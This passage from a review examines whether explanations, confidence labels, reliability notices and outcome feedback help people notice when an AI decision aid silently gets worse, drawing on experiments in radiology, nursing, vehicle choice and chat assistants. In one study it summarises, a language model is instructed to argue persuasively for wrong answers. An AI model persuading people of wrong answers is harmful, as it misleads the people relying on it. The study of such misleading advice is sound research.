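Such training needs many cases. Even an ideal observer would need more than 1,000 cases to detect ten drops in the aid's accuracy from 90% to 80%, which is about ten weeks of the radiologist's normal work. Ten drops to 60% would take only about 150 cases, but people who practise on large drops may not learn to look for small ones. An instructor could save time by showing only the aid's answer beside the correct one. At five seconds a case, a trainee could see 1,000 cases in less than an hour and a half. The trainee would practise judging whether errors have become more common, but not spotting the errors.

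## Whether explanations reveal a drop in quality

Explanations of why an aid made a recommendation could help people at the moment it fails, whereas training prepares them beforehand. If a radiologist could see that her aid had reported a tumour because of a smudge on the scan, she would know to reject the advice. If she saw several such mistakes in one week, she might suspect that the aid had got worse.

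Explanations can protect people from a silent drop in this way only if four things are true:

1. When the aid gets worse, its reasons get worse too.
2. Users look at the reasons.
3. Users can tell good reasons from bad ones.
4. Users who find the reasons bad reject the advice.

Small weaknesses at each step add up. Suppose bad reasons accompany 80% of wrong recommendations, users read 80% of those reasons, recognise 80% of the ones they read as bad, and reject the advice in 80% of those cases. The reasons would then lead users to reject only about 41% of the wrong recommendations.

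Explanations could also help people who never notice the drop. Someone who judges each recommendation by its explanation might reject the wrong ones without realising that they have become more common.

### Reasons, confidence figures and notices

Researchers often use the word "transparency" for several kinds of information, which could reveal a drop under different conditions.

| Information | Example | When it could reveal a drop |
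|---|---|---|
| Reasons for one recommendation | An outline around the shadow that led the aid to report a tumour | The reasons get visibly worse |
| Confidence in one recommendation | "Tumour, 90% sure" | The aid becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate |
| Notice about overall reliability | "Right on 78% of scans last month" | Someone measures the aid's accuracy and updates the notice |

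The aid produces its own reasons and confidence figures, and each concerns a single case. A notice describes the aid's record, so someone has to compare the aid's answers with the correct ones before writing it.

### Reasons and accuracy can change separately

Wang and Yin (2023), in *Watch Out for Updates*, changed the reasons for a model's predictions while keeping the predictions the same. They recruited people online to judge whether mushrooms were poisonous (361 people) or whether borrowers would default on loans (394 in one experiment and 412 in another). For each of 30 cases, participants first answered alone, then saw the model's prediction and the two features that had contributed most to it, and then gave a final answer.

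After 15 cases, the researchers announced that they were updating the model. Every group then saw the same predictions, but with different explanations. One group saw the two features that the old model would have highlighted. For a second group, about one of the two highlighted features was new, and for a third, both were nearly always new.

A model's explanations can therefore become strange without the model making more mistakes. A model can also become less accurate while its explanations still look sensible. Suppose a loan model predicts that people with a fair credit score and an income below $40,000 will default. If the economy improves and many of them repay, the model becomes less accurate, but its explanations still highlight the same two sensible features.

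### Noticing that the reasons have changed

In one of the two loan experiments, the model first highlighted features that people in a pilot study had considered irrelevant, such as the borrower's home state, and then switched to relevant ones, such as income. In the other, it made the opposite switch, which is closer to what a user might see if an aid got worse.

At the end, participants rated how strongly they agreed that the updated model used very different features. When the reasons had become more sensible, the group with the largest change gave ratings about 0.4 standard deviations higher than the group with no change. When the reasons had become less sensible, there was no reliable difference across all participants. The mushroom experiment showed a small difference of about 0.2 standard deviations.

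The people who noticed were mainly those who had learned how the old model worked. Wang and Yin chose the first 15 cases so that three patterns kept recurring, then asked three questions about them. In each experiment, only 27% to 29% of participants answered all three correctly. This group noticed even the change to less sensible reasons, with a difference of about 0.5 standard deviations.

These conditions made noticing easier than it would be after a silent drop. Participants knew about the update and could infer from the question that the features might have changed. A user who has never studied an aid's reasons has nothing to compare the new ones with.

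### Less trust, but the same reliance

When the loan model's reasons became less sensible, participants' satisfaction fell by about 0.4 standard deviations compared with the group that saw no change in the reasons. Trust fell by about 0.2, though that difference could be due to chance. Among participants who had learned the old patterns, trust fell by 0.5, a clearer difference. But participants kept accepting about the same share of the model's predictions, and the researchers found no reliable effect on acceptance even among those who understood the model best.

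Following the advice wasn't necessarily a mistake, since the predictions were no less accurate than those the other groups received. Participants also got no feedback on accuracy, so they could not check whether the strange reasons mattered. The result shows that people can dislike an aid's reasons and still follow its advice. However, among participants who had learned the patterns, those who thought the reasons had moved closer to their own knowledge also tended to accept more predictions, which is one sign that the two are linked.

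Changed reasons can also reassure people. In all three experiments, participants who saw a larger change in the reasons tended to think the new model was more accurate. Wang and Yin suggest that people expect updates to be improvements. If so, when an update makes an aid worse, users might take its unfamiliar reasons as a sign of improvement.

### People look less closely at a good aid

An aid's reasons for its advice are most useful when it has just started to fail, but people who are used to a good aid may have stopped reading them. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues studied how people use reasons from better and worse aids. They asked 193 people to choose between two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The better choice depended on speed, fuel use, how easily others could detect the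 vehicle, and hazards such as storms along its route.

An aid recommended one of the two vehicles. Half the participants saw only its final score for each vehicle. The other half also saw which hazards it had counted and how much it had added or subtracted for each. The aid's mistakes were either overlooking a hazard or miscalculating its effect, so participants who saw the fuller display could locate the exact mistake by comparing the display with the map.

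The aid was right on 65% of missions for some participants and 90% for others. When given the fuller reasons, participants rejected 76% of the less accurate aid's wrong recommendations but only 65% of the more accurate aid's. Without the fuller reasons, participants made poorer use of correct advice from the less accurate aid than from the more accurate one. The fuller reasons eliminated this difference.

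Gegoff and colleagues think people with the better aid checked its reasons less carefully, but they did not track where people looked. Some participants may have looked at the reasons without understanding them. The figure for the better aid is also rough, because that aid gave each participant no more than 12 wrong recommendations.

The aid's reliability stayed constant for each person, so the experiment can't show what happens after a drop. If an aid's wrong recommendations rose from 10 to 35 in every 100 and its user still rejected 65% of them, the user would accept about 12 wrong recommendations instead of 3 or 4. A user who rejected 76% would accept about 8 of the 35.

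### Reasons mostly help people accept right advice

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) used a similar task with an aid that was right 75% of the time. Each of 131 students completed 100 missions with a display that showed few of the aid's reasons and 100 with one that showed its full calculation.

| | Few reasons | Full reasons |
|---|---|---|
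| Right recommendations accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Average time for a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |

(The original paper printed the first row the wrong way round in one table, as Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2025) note in *Correction*.)

The full reasons helped, but almost entirely by persuading students to accept correct advice. Students also decided faster when they had more to read, probably because the display did some of the calculation for them. They may have used it as a shortcut rather than to check the aid.

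This limits how much the reasons can protect people when the aid gets worse. At 75% reliability, the rates in the table imply that students are right on about 86.5% of missions with full reasons and 82.5% with few. If the aid's reliability fell to 50% and the rates stayed the same, students would be right on 82% and 79%. They would still do better with full reasons, but their accuracy would fall slightly more (4.5 points instead of 3.5).

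*Transparent systems, opaque results* describes further evidence for this, a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency greatly improved accuracy and also made people depend more on the automation. This is good while the aid works well, but users who depend more on it could be harmed more if it gets worse.

### Nurses who followed the prediction over the data

The vehicle experiments leave open the possibility that professionals would reject a wrong recommendation if the data in front of them clearly contradicted it. A study of nursing at Ohio State University is strong evidence against this. Morey, Rayo and Woods describe their study in *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025).

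The 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses each reviewed ten historical intensive care cases and rated how concerned they were about each patient. They always saw the patient's vital signs and laboratory results. Depending on the experimental condition, they worked without AI, with an AI prediction of the patient's chance of needing emergency attention, with AI annotations that highlighted relevant data, or with both.

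Participants did 53% to 67% better than without AI when the predictions were most accurate, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. (Ohio State University's news release, *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025), gives the improvement as 50% to 60%.) Adding annotations to the predictions made little difference. According to the university, performance collapsed even when the accompanying data did not support the prediction, which was shown as a solid red bar.

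The loss can exceed 100% because it measures the change in participants' concern as a percentage of the gap between their average ratings for emergency and other patients without AI. For example, if they rate emergency patients 7 out of 10 on average without AI and other patients 4, the gap is 3 points. If a misleading prediction lowers their concern for a typical emergency patient by 3 points, the loss is 100%, and they are no more worried about that patient than about a stable one. If it lowers their concern by 3.6 points, the loss is 120%, and the emergency patient's rating falls to 3.4, below that of a typical stable patient.

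Without AI, participants easily handled some cases on which the algorithm performed poorly, but they consistently misjudged these cases when shown a misleading prediction. The prediction seemed to change how they assessed the patient. Morey and colleagues argue that participants had not stopped trying or deliberately left the decision to the AI.

Accurate predictions could not easily make up for misleading ones. Participants would do worse with the AI than without it if more than about 36% of its predictions were misleading. This estimate assumes that every prediction is either as good as the best or as bad as the worst, and it uses the midpoints of the reported ranges, a 60% gain and a 108% loss. A real aid would also make many predictions between these extremes.

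The study examined wrong predictions among ten cases, not a lasting fall in quality, so participants had little chance to learn that the aid was unreliable. Most were students. Participants might have paid more attention to the data if the display had made the prediction less prominent. But the annotations alone also influenced them in both directions, though less strongly, so hiding the prediction would not have removed the risk.

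### A degraded aid can stay just as confident

A confidence rating is much quicker to read than a list of reasons. Tatasciore and colleagues also tested this kind of display, showing about half of their students a label beside each recommendation that said the aid was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. The students learned that these labels meant 90% and 60% sure, and the advice was right at those rates.

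Even so, students with the labels did no better overall than students without them. They rejected 74% of wrong advice when the aid was somewhat confident and 64% when it was highly confident. But they also accepted more of the right advice when the aid was highly confident (91% compared with 87%). The labels changed how willing students were to agree with the aid but didn't help them tell right advice from wrong.

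Confidence figures have worked better elsewhere. Tatasciore and colleagues describe an experiment by McGuirl and Sarter in which pilots dealt with ice on their aircraft. Pilots who saw the aid's current confidence were less likely to accept its advice uncritically than pilots who knew only its overall reliability. But many of the pilots who saw the current confidence rejected all low-confidence advice, including advice that was right.

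In principle, confidence labels could reveal a drop far sooner than errors do. Suppose the aid in the vehicle experiment meets harder cases and marks 20% of its advice as highly confident instead of 50%. If the labels stay accurate, its reliability has fallen from 75% to 66%. To reach odds of 100 to 1 that something has changed, an ideal observer needs about 24 cases when counting labels and about 228 when counting errors. Counting errors also requires recognising every error, while counting labels doesn't require knowing whether any of the advice was right.

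Confidence scores can reveal a drop in quality only if the aid becomes less confident as it becomes less accurate, and it may not. A model typically calculates its confidence from patterns it learned in training, without comparing its recent answers with the truth. Suppose a radiologist's aid has learned that bright spots of a certain shape are almost always tumours, and reports them with 95% confidence. If a new scanner makes harmless tissue look the same, the aid will report tumours that are not there, still with 95% confidence. Challen and colleagues warned of this danger in medical AI.

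The students' responses allow a rough estimate of the harm from an outdated label. Suppose the vehicle aid's highly confident advice falls from 90% to 60% correct, but the label stays the same. In 50 such cases, the number of wrong recommendations rises from 5 to 20. A student who rejects 64% of wrong recommendations would then accept about 7 instead of 2. If the label changed to "somewhat confident", the student would accept about 5 of the 20, but would also reject about one more of the 30 right recommendations. Correcting the label would therefore undo only a small part of the harm in this task.

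### Prompting people to doubt the aid

Tatasciore and Loft (2025), in *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice*, used another vehicle experiment to test whether it helps to prompt people to examine an aid's reasons. When a participant's trust was inappropriate, a message told them to take their time and check the display carefully. Fuller reasons again made people more accurate and faster, but the message did not make them more accurate, with or without the fuller reasons.

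The message told participants to be careful without saying what might be wrong. A counter-explanation gives a reason to doubt the recommendation. For example, if an aid reports a tumour, the counter-explanation might be that the shadow has the smooth edge of a harmless cyst. A trust-adaptive system would show counter-explanations when the user seems to trust the aid too much, and supporting reasons when the user seems to trust it too little.

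Counter-explanations are well suited to silent degradation, because people may trust an aid most after it has worked well for a long time. But they can also lead people to reject right answers. Suppose they lead the radiologist to reject an extra 30% of wrong recommendations and an extra 5% of right ones. If the aid is 90% accurate, she avoids 3 errors in 100 scans but makes 4.5 new ones, which is 1.5 more errors than she would make without counter-explanations. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, she avoids 12 errors and makes 3 new ones, which is 9 fewer than without them.

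A trust-adaptive system also responds to the user's trust rather than the aid's quality. In the experiment by Holland and colleagues, trust ratings barely moved as the aid got worse, so a system that relied on such ratings would have shown about as many counter-explanations at the end as at the start. If the degraded aid writes its own counter-explanations, they may be no better than its recommendations.

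### Telling users that the aid has got worse

A hospital could avoid most of these difficulties by telling its radiologists that their aid is now right on only 60% of scans. The radiologists would then not need to read the aid's reasons or count its errors. A radiologist who had kept her old cutoffs after such a drop could recover nearly all of the avoidable loss by believing the notice and ignoring the aid.

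With an accurate notice like this, the drop no longer comes without warning, so people don't have to infer it from the aid's errors. If they recover after a notice, that shows they can act on knowledge of the aid's quality, but not that they would have discovered the drop themselves.

The vehicle experiment by Gegoff and colleagues offers limited evidence about such notices. Participants with the 65% aid read beforehand that errors might be relatively common, while those with the 90% aid read that errors would be occasional. When the aid gave full reasons, the 65% group rejected more of the wrong advice. But all participants learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, so the warning may not have caused the difference.

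An organisation can measure a drop faster than any one user. One radiologist takes about a week to see enough scans to detect a fall in the AI's accuracy from 90% to 80%, but ten radiologists together see the same number in about half a day. The hospital still needs to know which answers were wrong, and finding out may take months for some tumours.

Users also have to read the notice and believe it. Some Claude Code users may have missed Anthropic's notices about the lower reasoning setting, and students in the third ship experiment started with estimates below the 90% they had read about. An outdated notice is more dangerous. If the radiologist's screen still shows last year's figure of 90%, she has a reason to treat the aid's new errors as bad luck.

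## What feedback people need in order to adapt

Users can check an aid's record themselves if they get outcome feedback, meaning they learn the correct answer after a decision. How much this helps when an aid gets worse without warning depends on when the answers arrive, which cases they cover, and whether they show the aid's performance or only the user's.

### Kinds of feedback

Feedback is immediate if the radiologist learns after each scan whether the patient has a tumour. In practice, she may have to wait for a biopsy. Suppose results take six weeks and her aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%. At 20 scans each working day, she reads 600 scans after the drop before she gets a result for any of them. If she keeps her old cutoffs, she makes about 54 more errors on those scans than she would with the best cutoffs for a 60% aid. The results she gets during those six weeks are for scans she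 read before the drop, so the aid still seems as accurate as before.

Partial feedback covers only some cases, and often not a random selection. Suppose half of all scans show a tumour, the radiologist accepts every answer, and only patients with a reported tumour get a biopsy. At first the aid is right on 90% of both kinds of scan. In 100 scans, the biopsies reveal its 5 false alarms but not its 5 misses. An update then makes it miss 15 tumours instead of 5, which lowers its reliability to 80%, but the biopsies still reveal only 5 errors. The only visible change is that the aid now reports 40 tumours instead of 50.

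If a monthly report shows that a radiologist's accuracy has fallen from 92% to 72%, she knows that something is wrong, but the cause could be the aid, harder scans or her own tiredness. Feedback on each answer is more useful when there are only two options, because she can work out whether the aid was right. For example, the aid was wrong if she accepted its answer of "tumour" and was wrong, or rejected it and was right.

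This inference often fails when there are more than two options. For example, chess players who rejected the assistant's suggestion learned only whether their own move was good, not whether the suggestion was also good.

### Five conversations with an assistant

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) compared people who got immediate feedback with people who got none. Its four experiments had 123, 128, 420 and 386 participants after exclusions and produced 3,563 conversations. In the fourth, 263 participants made decisions and the others acted as advisers.

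Participants first answered 30 two-option questions, mostly about physics, probability and logic. One question was whether the Earth, shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, would be smoother than the ball. Participants were right only about half the time. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answers.

In the first three experiments, the adviser was a language model that the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. It argued for the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant. People in the feedback groups learned the correct answer after each conversation.

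The table shows how many participants adopted the model's answer in the fifth conversation, depending on how often it had been right before.

| Experiment | Participants' initial confidence | Always right | Right half the time | Never right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, with feedback | 21% | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, no feedback | 23% | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, with feedback | 95% | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, no feedback | 95% | 38% | – | 48% |

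With feedback, four conversations were enough for people to treat good and bad assistants differently. Without feedback, the assistant's record made no reliable difference to how people treated it, and the gap between 38% and 48% could easily be chance. The third experiment randomly assigned people to receive feedback or not, so pre-existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

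In the third experiment, the fifth question was the one each participant had earlier answered correctly with the most confidence, and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Of the people who had seen the model be right four times, 67% therefore gave up a correct answer, compared with 38% of those who had worked with an equally good assistant but got no feedback. Feedback on a good aid can thus make its first failures more harmful, because it has taught people, correctly, to trust the aid.

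The study mainly tests how people learn about an assistant's quality, not how they respond when it drops. The model's accuracy followed the same pattern throughout the first four conversations, and the session ended before anyone could react to a wrong fifth answer. But participants started with high expectations. In the fourth experiment, 83% of participants who disagreed with the language model in the first conversation adopted its answer. People who got a bad assistant therefore had to give up a favourable expectation, but not one built on a long run of good advice.

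Even with feedback, many people kept following bad advice. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the answer of a model that had been wrong four times out of four. Jones and colleagues estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance, given how unsure participants were about that question. The same participants rated the model only 2.5 out of 7 for reliability. With two options, it makes sense to choose the opposite answer if an adviser is always wrong, but four cases may be too few to make anyone confident that it is.

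In the third experiment, half of the participants got a one-line message stating an answer instead of a conversation, which is closer to an ordinary decision aid. With feedback, 25% followed a wrong message if the earlier messages had been right, and 6% did if the earlier messages had been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 19% and 16%. People can therefore learn from feedback on a recommendation without discussing it.

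The fourth experiment gave everyone feedback and compared the language model with human advisers. The model was more persuasive when it had always been right than when it had been right half the time (90% against 55%), but past accuracy made little difference for human advisers (51% against 45%). Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers often couldn't explain even a correct answer convincingly, which may have cancelled out the benefit of a good record.

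### Feedback that left trust unchanged

Holland and Neyedli (2025), in *The Influence of Performance Feedback on Trust and Self-Confidence*, gave people far more feedback, but their trust did not follow the aid's reliability. The set-up was much like Holland and colleagues' blue and orange experiment. One group's aid again fell from 100% to 50% reliability in steps of 10 points, one step every 50 images, while the other group's aid improved by the same steps. Participants rated their trust every ten images. This time, the 80 online participants saw the aid's recommendation before giving any answer and learned the true answer after every image.

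Trust stayed about level in both groups. (One sentence in the paper's discussion mentions a decrease in both, which contradicts the reported results.) The group that started with the perfect aid gave higher trust ratings, and there was no reliable sign that this gap narrowed. Yet by the end, that group's aid was no better than chance, while the other group's was perfect.

Participants' accuracy rose and fell with the aid's reliability, more steeply in the group whose aid got worse. Holland and Neyedli conclude that people kept relying on the aid, and that those who had started with a good one relied on it more. They did not directly measure how often participants accepted its advice.

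Holland and Neyedli's result seems to conflict with the finding by Jones and colleagues that feedback makes people more discriminating. The results may differ because Jones and colleagues looked mainly at what people did, and Holland and Neyedli mainly at what people said about their trust. But this can't be the whole explanation, because participants in the conversation experiments also gave the bad assistant lower ratings when they had feedback.

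The contrast in quality was also larger in the conversation experiments, where some assistants were always right and others always wrong. A 10-point drop is much harder to notice. But by the last block the aid had lost 50 points, and participants had seen the true answer 250 times. They had plenty of evidence that the aid had got worse, although the gradual change may have kept any one block from seeming very different from the one before.

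A better explanation may be that people learn an aid's quality at the start and then revise their opinion too little. In both studies, people who got feedback trusted an aid more if its early advice had been good. Only Holland and Neyedli later changed the aid. If so, the results don't conflict, and feedback is more effective at shaping people's first opinion of an aid than at correcting it later.

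The ship experiments are evidence against a strong version of this view. Students in those experiments also saw the correct answer every time, and their estimates changed after the aid did. However, they were estimating the chance that the next recommendation would be right, while participants in the image experiment rated how far they agreed with the statement "I can trust the automated system". People may find it easier to leave their rating of such a general statement unchanged.

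In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed the 7,200 estimates from their earlier experiment with an AI assistant. After seeing whether the assistant had been right, people left their estimate unchanged 67.3% of the time. They were more likely to change it when the outcome was further from what they had expected.

The earlier finding that people revised about half as much as Bayes' rule required includes these unchanged answers. Without them, people revised about 95% as much as the rule required, but excluding unchanged answers would raise the figure regardless of why they were unchanged. People might have repeated an answer because they had learned nothing, had changed their mind by only a point or two, or had rounded to a convenient number.

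Such habits could hide some real changes in trust in the image experiment. They probably can't hide all of them, because the assistant's users still moved in the right direction on average, even though they had seen only one new outcome between estimates instead of ten. The image experiment also doesn't show that feedback had no effect, since every participant received it. A group without feedback might have ended with a worse or better opinion of the aid.

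### Overreacting to the latest result

*Impact of Model Interpretability and Outcome Feedback on Trust in AI* (Ahn, Almaatouq and colleagues, 2024) compared feedback with explanations in two experiments with 1,511 people in total. Participants read about couples who had met through speed dating and predicted how likely each couple was to want a second date. They then saw the prediction of an AI that was right about 79% of the time, and could revise their own. Some participants also saw which facts the AI had relied on, and some learned after each couple whether the pair had gone on a second date.

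The researchers measured reliance by how far people moved towards the AI:

weight of advice = (final prediction − first prediction) / (AI's prediction − first prediction)

Suppose someone first says 40% and the AI says 60%. If they move to 50%, the weight is 0.5. If they move to 70%, past the AI's answer, the weight is 1.5. If they move to 30%, away from the AI's answer, the weight is −0.5.

Feedback raised the average weight by about 0.3 standard deviations in both experiments. Explanations had smaller, unreliable effects. Feedback made people's predictions more accurate in only one experiment, and only slightly.

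One reason for the small gain is that feedback made extreme responses more common. The share of predictions that overshot the AI rose from 8.5% to 21.3%, and the share that contradicted it rose from 3.2% to 6.6%. Mild overshooting did little harm on average, but people tended to lose accuracy when they contradicted the AI or moved more than twice the distance from their first guess to its prediction. After following advice that turned out worse than their own first guess, people gave the next advice less weight and made a less accurate prediction.

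The AI's quality stayed constant, so these reactions were mostly mistakes. A single outcome is weak evidence of whether a percentage prediction was good. Even if the AI's percentages are perfectly accurate, three in ten couples given a 70% chance of a second date will not go on one. If the AI did get worse, the same tendency to discount its advice after a bad result would help people adapt faster. Showing people the latest result alongside the AI's record over the last 50 or 100 cases might make them less likely to overreact while the AI is still good, but the experiments did not test this.

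### Delayed results and misplaced blame

When a result depends on several decisions, people also have to work out which one caused it. Parakh and Feigh (2026) studied this with a naval battle game in *Biased Error Attribution in Multi-Agent Human-AI Systems Under Delayed Feedback*. They analysed 26 players, who each commanded five aircraft in six games of up to seven minutes. Once a minute, one AI adviser recommended how many aircraft to use for defence and another recommended how many to use for attack. Players saw a running score but were not told how much each decision had contributed to it.

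The timing of the defence affected the score most. Players scored best when they sent aircraft to defend late and a few at a time, but the defence adviser tended to send several as soon as the enemy arrived. After a bad game, many players kept the same defence and delayed their attack instead, even though the timing of the attack affected the score less.

Parakh and Feigh infer from this behaviour that players blamed the wrong adviser. They asked players what they thought each adviser had got wrong, but did not analyse the answers for this paper. Some players may have delayed their attack to keep aircraft in reserve, without blaming the attack adviser. The researchers identified the best strategy from the scores in these games, not from a proof. Because no group received immediate feedback, the experiment can't show how much of the problem came from the delay in feedback.

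The study also shows how a score can mislead people about the quality of an aid. Players had poorly trained advisers in the easy games and fully trained ones in the harder games. Scores were generally higher in the easy games, so a player who judged the advisers by the final score would have tended to prefer the worse ones. Similarly, a hospital that gets easier patients just as its aid gets worse could see its results improve.

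Delayed feedback can reveal a silent drop in the aid's performance only if someone records what the aid recommended in each case, what the user first thought and what the user finally decided. Otherwise, when a biopsy result arrives six weeks later, the radiologist may remember that she missed the tumour but forget that the aid had marked the scan as clear, and so blame herself, as the chess players did.

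### Learning from agreement

A user who never learns the correct answers can still compare the aid's answers with her own. Suppose there are two options, she decides before seeing the advice, and her errors are independent of the aid's. The two agree whenever both are right or both are wrong. If she is right with probability a and the aid with probability r, then

agreement = a × r + (1 − a) × (1 − r)

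The radiologist is right on 80% of scans. With an aid that is 90% accurate, both are right on 72% of scans and both are wrong on 2%, so they agree on 74%. If the aid's accuracy falls to 60%, both are right on 48% and both are wrong on 8%, so they agree on 56%.

The radiologist could therefore notice the drop without learning any correct answers. But her agreement with the aid falls by only 18 points, to 56%, so an ideal observer would need about 61 scans to be 100 to 1 sure of the drop, compared with 15 if the correct answers were known. Agreement also doesn't show whether the aid or the radiologist has got worse, because it would also fall to 56% if the aid's accuracy stayed at 90% and hers fell to 57.5%.

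She can learn more by paying attention to how sure she is. Suppose she is 95% sure on half of the scans and 65% sure on the other half, and is right at those rates. When the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 60%, her agreement with it falls from 86% to 59% on the scans she is more sure about, but only from 62% to 53% on the rest. A disagreement is therefore much stronger evidence against the aid when she is confident of her own answer.

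*The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation* (Pescetelli and Yeung, 2018; published in a journal in 2021) proposes that people learn about advisers in this way. In the first experiment, 46 volunteers saw two boxes of dots for about a sixth of a second and judged which contained more. They rated their confidence, heard the opinion of one of four virtual advisers, and answered again. Two advisers were right 80% of the time and two 60%. Half of the volunteers learned after each trial whether their final answer was wrong. The other half learned only their own score at the end of each block, which could not show them which advisers were better because all four appeared equally often.

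Overall, people trusted the accurate advisers more and moved further towards their opinions. The researchers found no reliable difference between the groups with and without feedback. In the group without feedback, the accurate advisers clearly had more influence on people's answers, but the difference in trust ratings could have been due to chance. With only 23 people in each group, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit of feedback.

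It is impressive that anyone learned without feedback, because agreement alone was a weak clue to an adviser's accuracy. People were right only about 71% of the time on this hard task, so they would have agreed with an 80% accurate adviser on about 62% of trials and with a 60% accurate adviser on about 54%. That is a difference of about eight agreements over the 100 times each adviser gave advice. The advisers' accuracy never changed, so the experiment doesn't show whether people could use the same clue to notice a decline.

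### When agreement stops being informative

If the radiologist sees the advice before making up her mind, it can influence her answer. Suppose she then goes along with the aid on 80% of the scans where she would otherwise have disagreed. She now agrees with the 90% aid on about 95% of scans and with the 60% aid on about 91%. The drop in agreement is now less than 4 points instead of 18, and an ideal observer would need about 420 scans to detect it. If she goes along with the aid every time, agreement is 100% whether the aid is good or bad. If she writes down her answer before seeing the advice, agreement between the two still drops by the full 18 points when the aid gets worse, but every case takes some extra time.

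Shared errors are harder to deal with, because they can make a worse aid look better. Suppose the aid's accuracy falls from 90% to 80%, and all of its new errors are on scans that the radiologist also misreads, for example because blurred images mislead both. Before the drop, both were right on 72 of every 100 scans and both were wrong on 2. After it, both are still right on 72, but both are wrong on 12. Agreement has risen from 74% to 84%, so the aid seems to her to have improved.

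Pescetelli and Yeung point out that anyone who judges advisers by agreement will overrate those who share their mistakes. They report that when people's errors were related to an adviser's, trust developed differently with feedback than without it. A radiologist's errors could well be related to those of an aid that learned from radiologists' past judgements.

Participants in the conversation experiments couldn't judge the assistant's accuracy by how often it agreed with them either, which may be why they learned so little without feedback. Jones and colleagues chose the first four questions so that each participant had been confidently right on two and confidently wrong on two. An assistant that was always right agreed with the participant only on the two they had gotten right, and one that was always wrong agreed only on the two they had gotten wrong. Both therefore agreed with the participant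 twice, on answers the participant felt sure about.

Participants without feedback could still often tell when an argument was bad. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, when they disagreed with the model, they adopted its answer 81% of the time if it was correct and 48% if it was wrong. But in the fifth conversation, they followed a model that had made four bad arguments about as readily as one that had made none. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer, but not confident enough to conclude that the model was unreliable.

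A hospital could avoid relying on agreement between the aid and the radiologist by checking a random sample of all scans with a more accurate test. If it promptly checked one scan in 20, each radiologist would get one reliable result a day. An ideal observer would need about 15 working days of these results to detect a fall in the aid's accuracy from 90% to 60%. Detecting a fall to 80% would take about 104 working days, or about ten if ten radiologists pooled their results.
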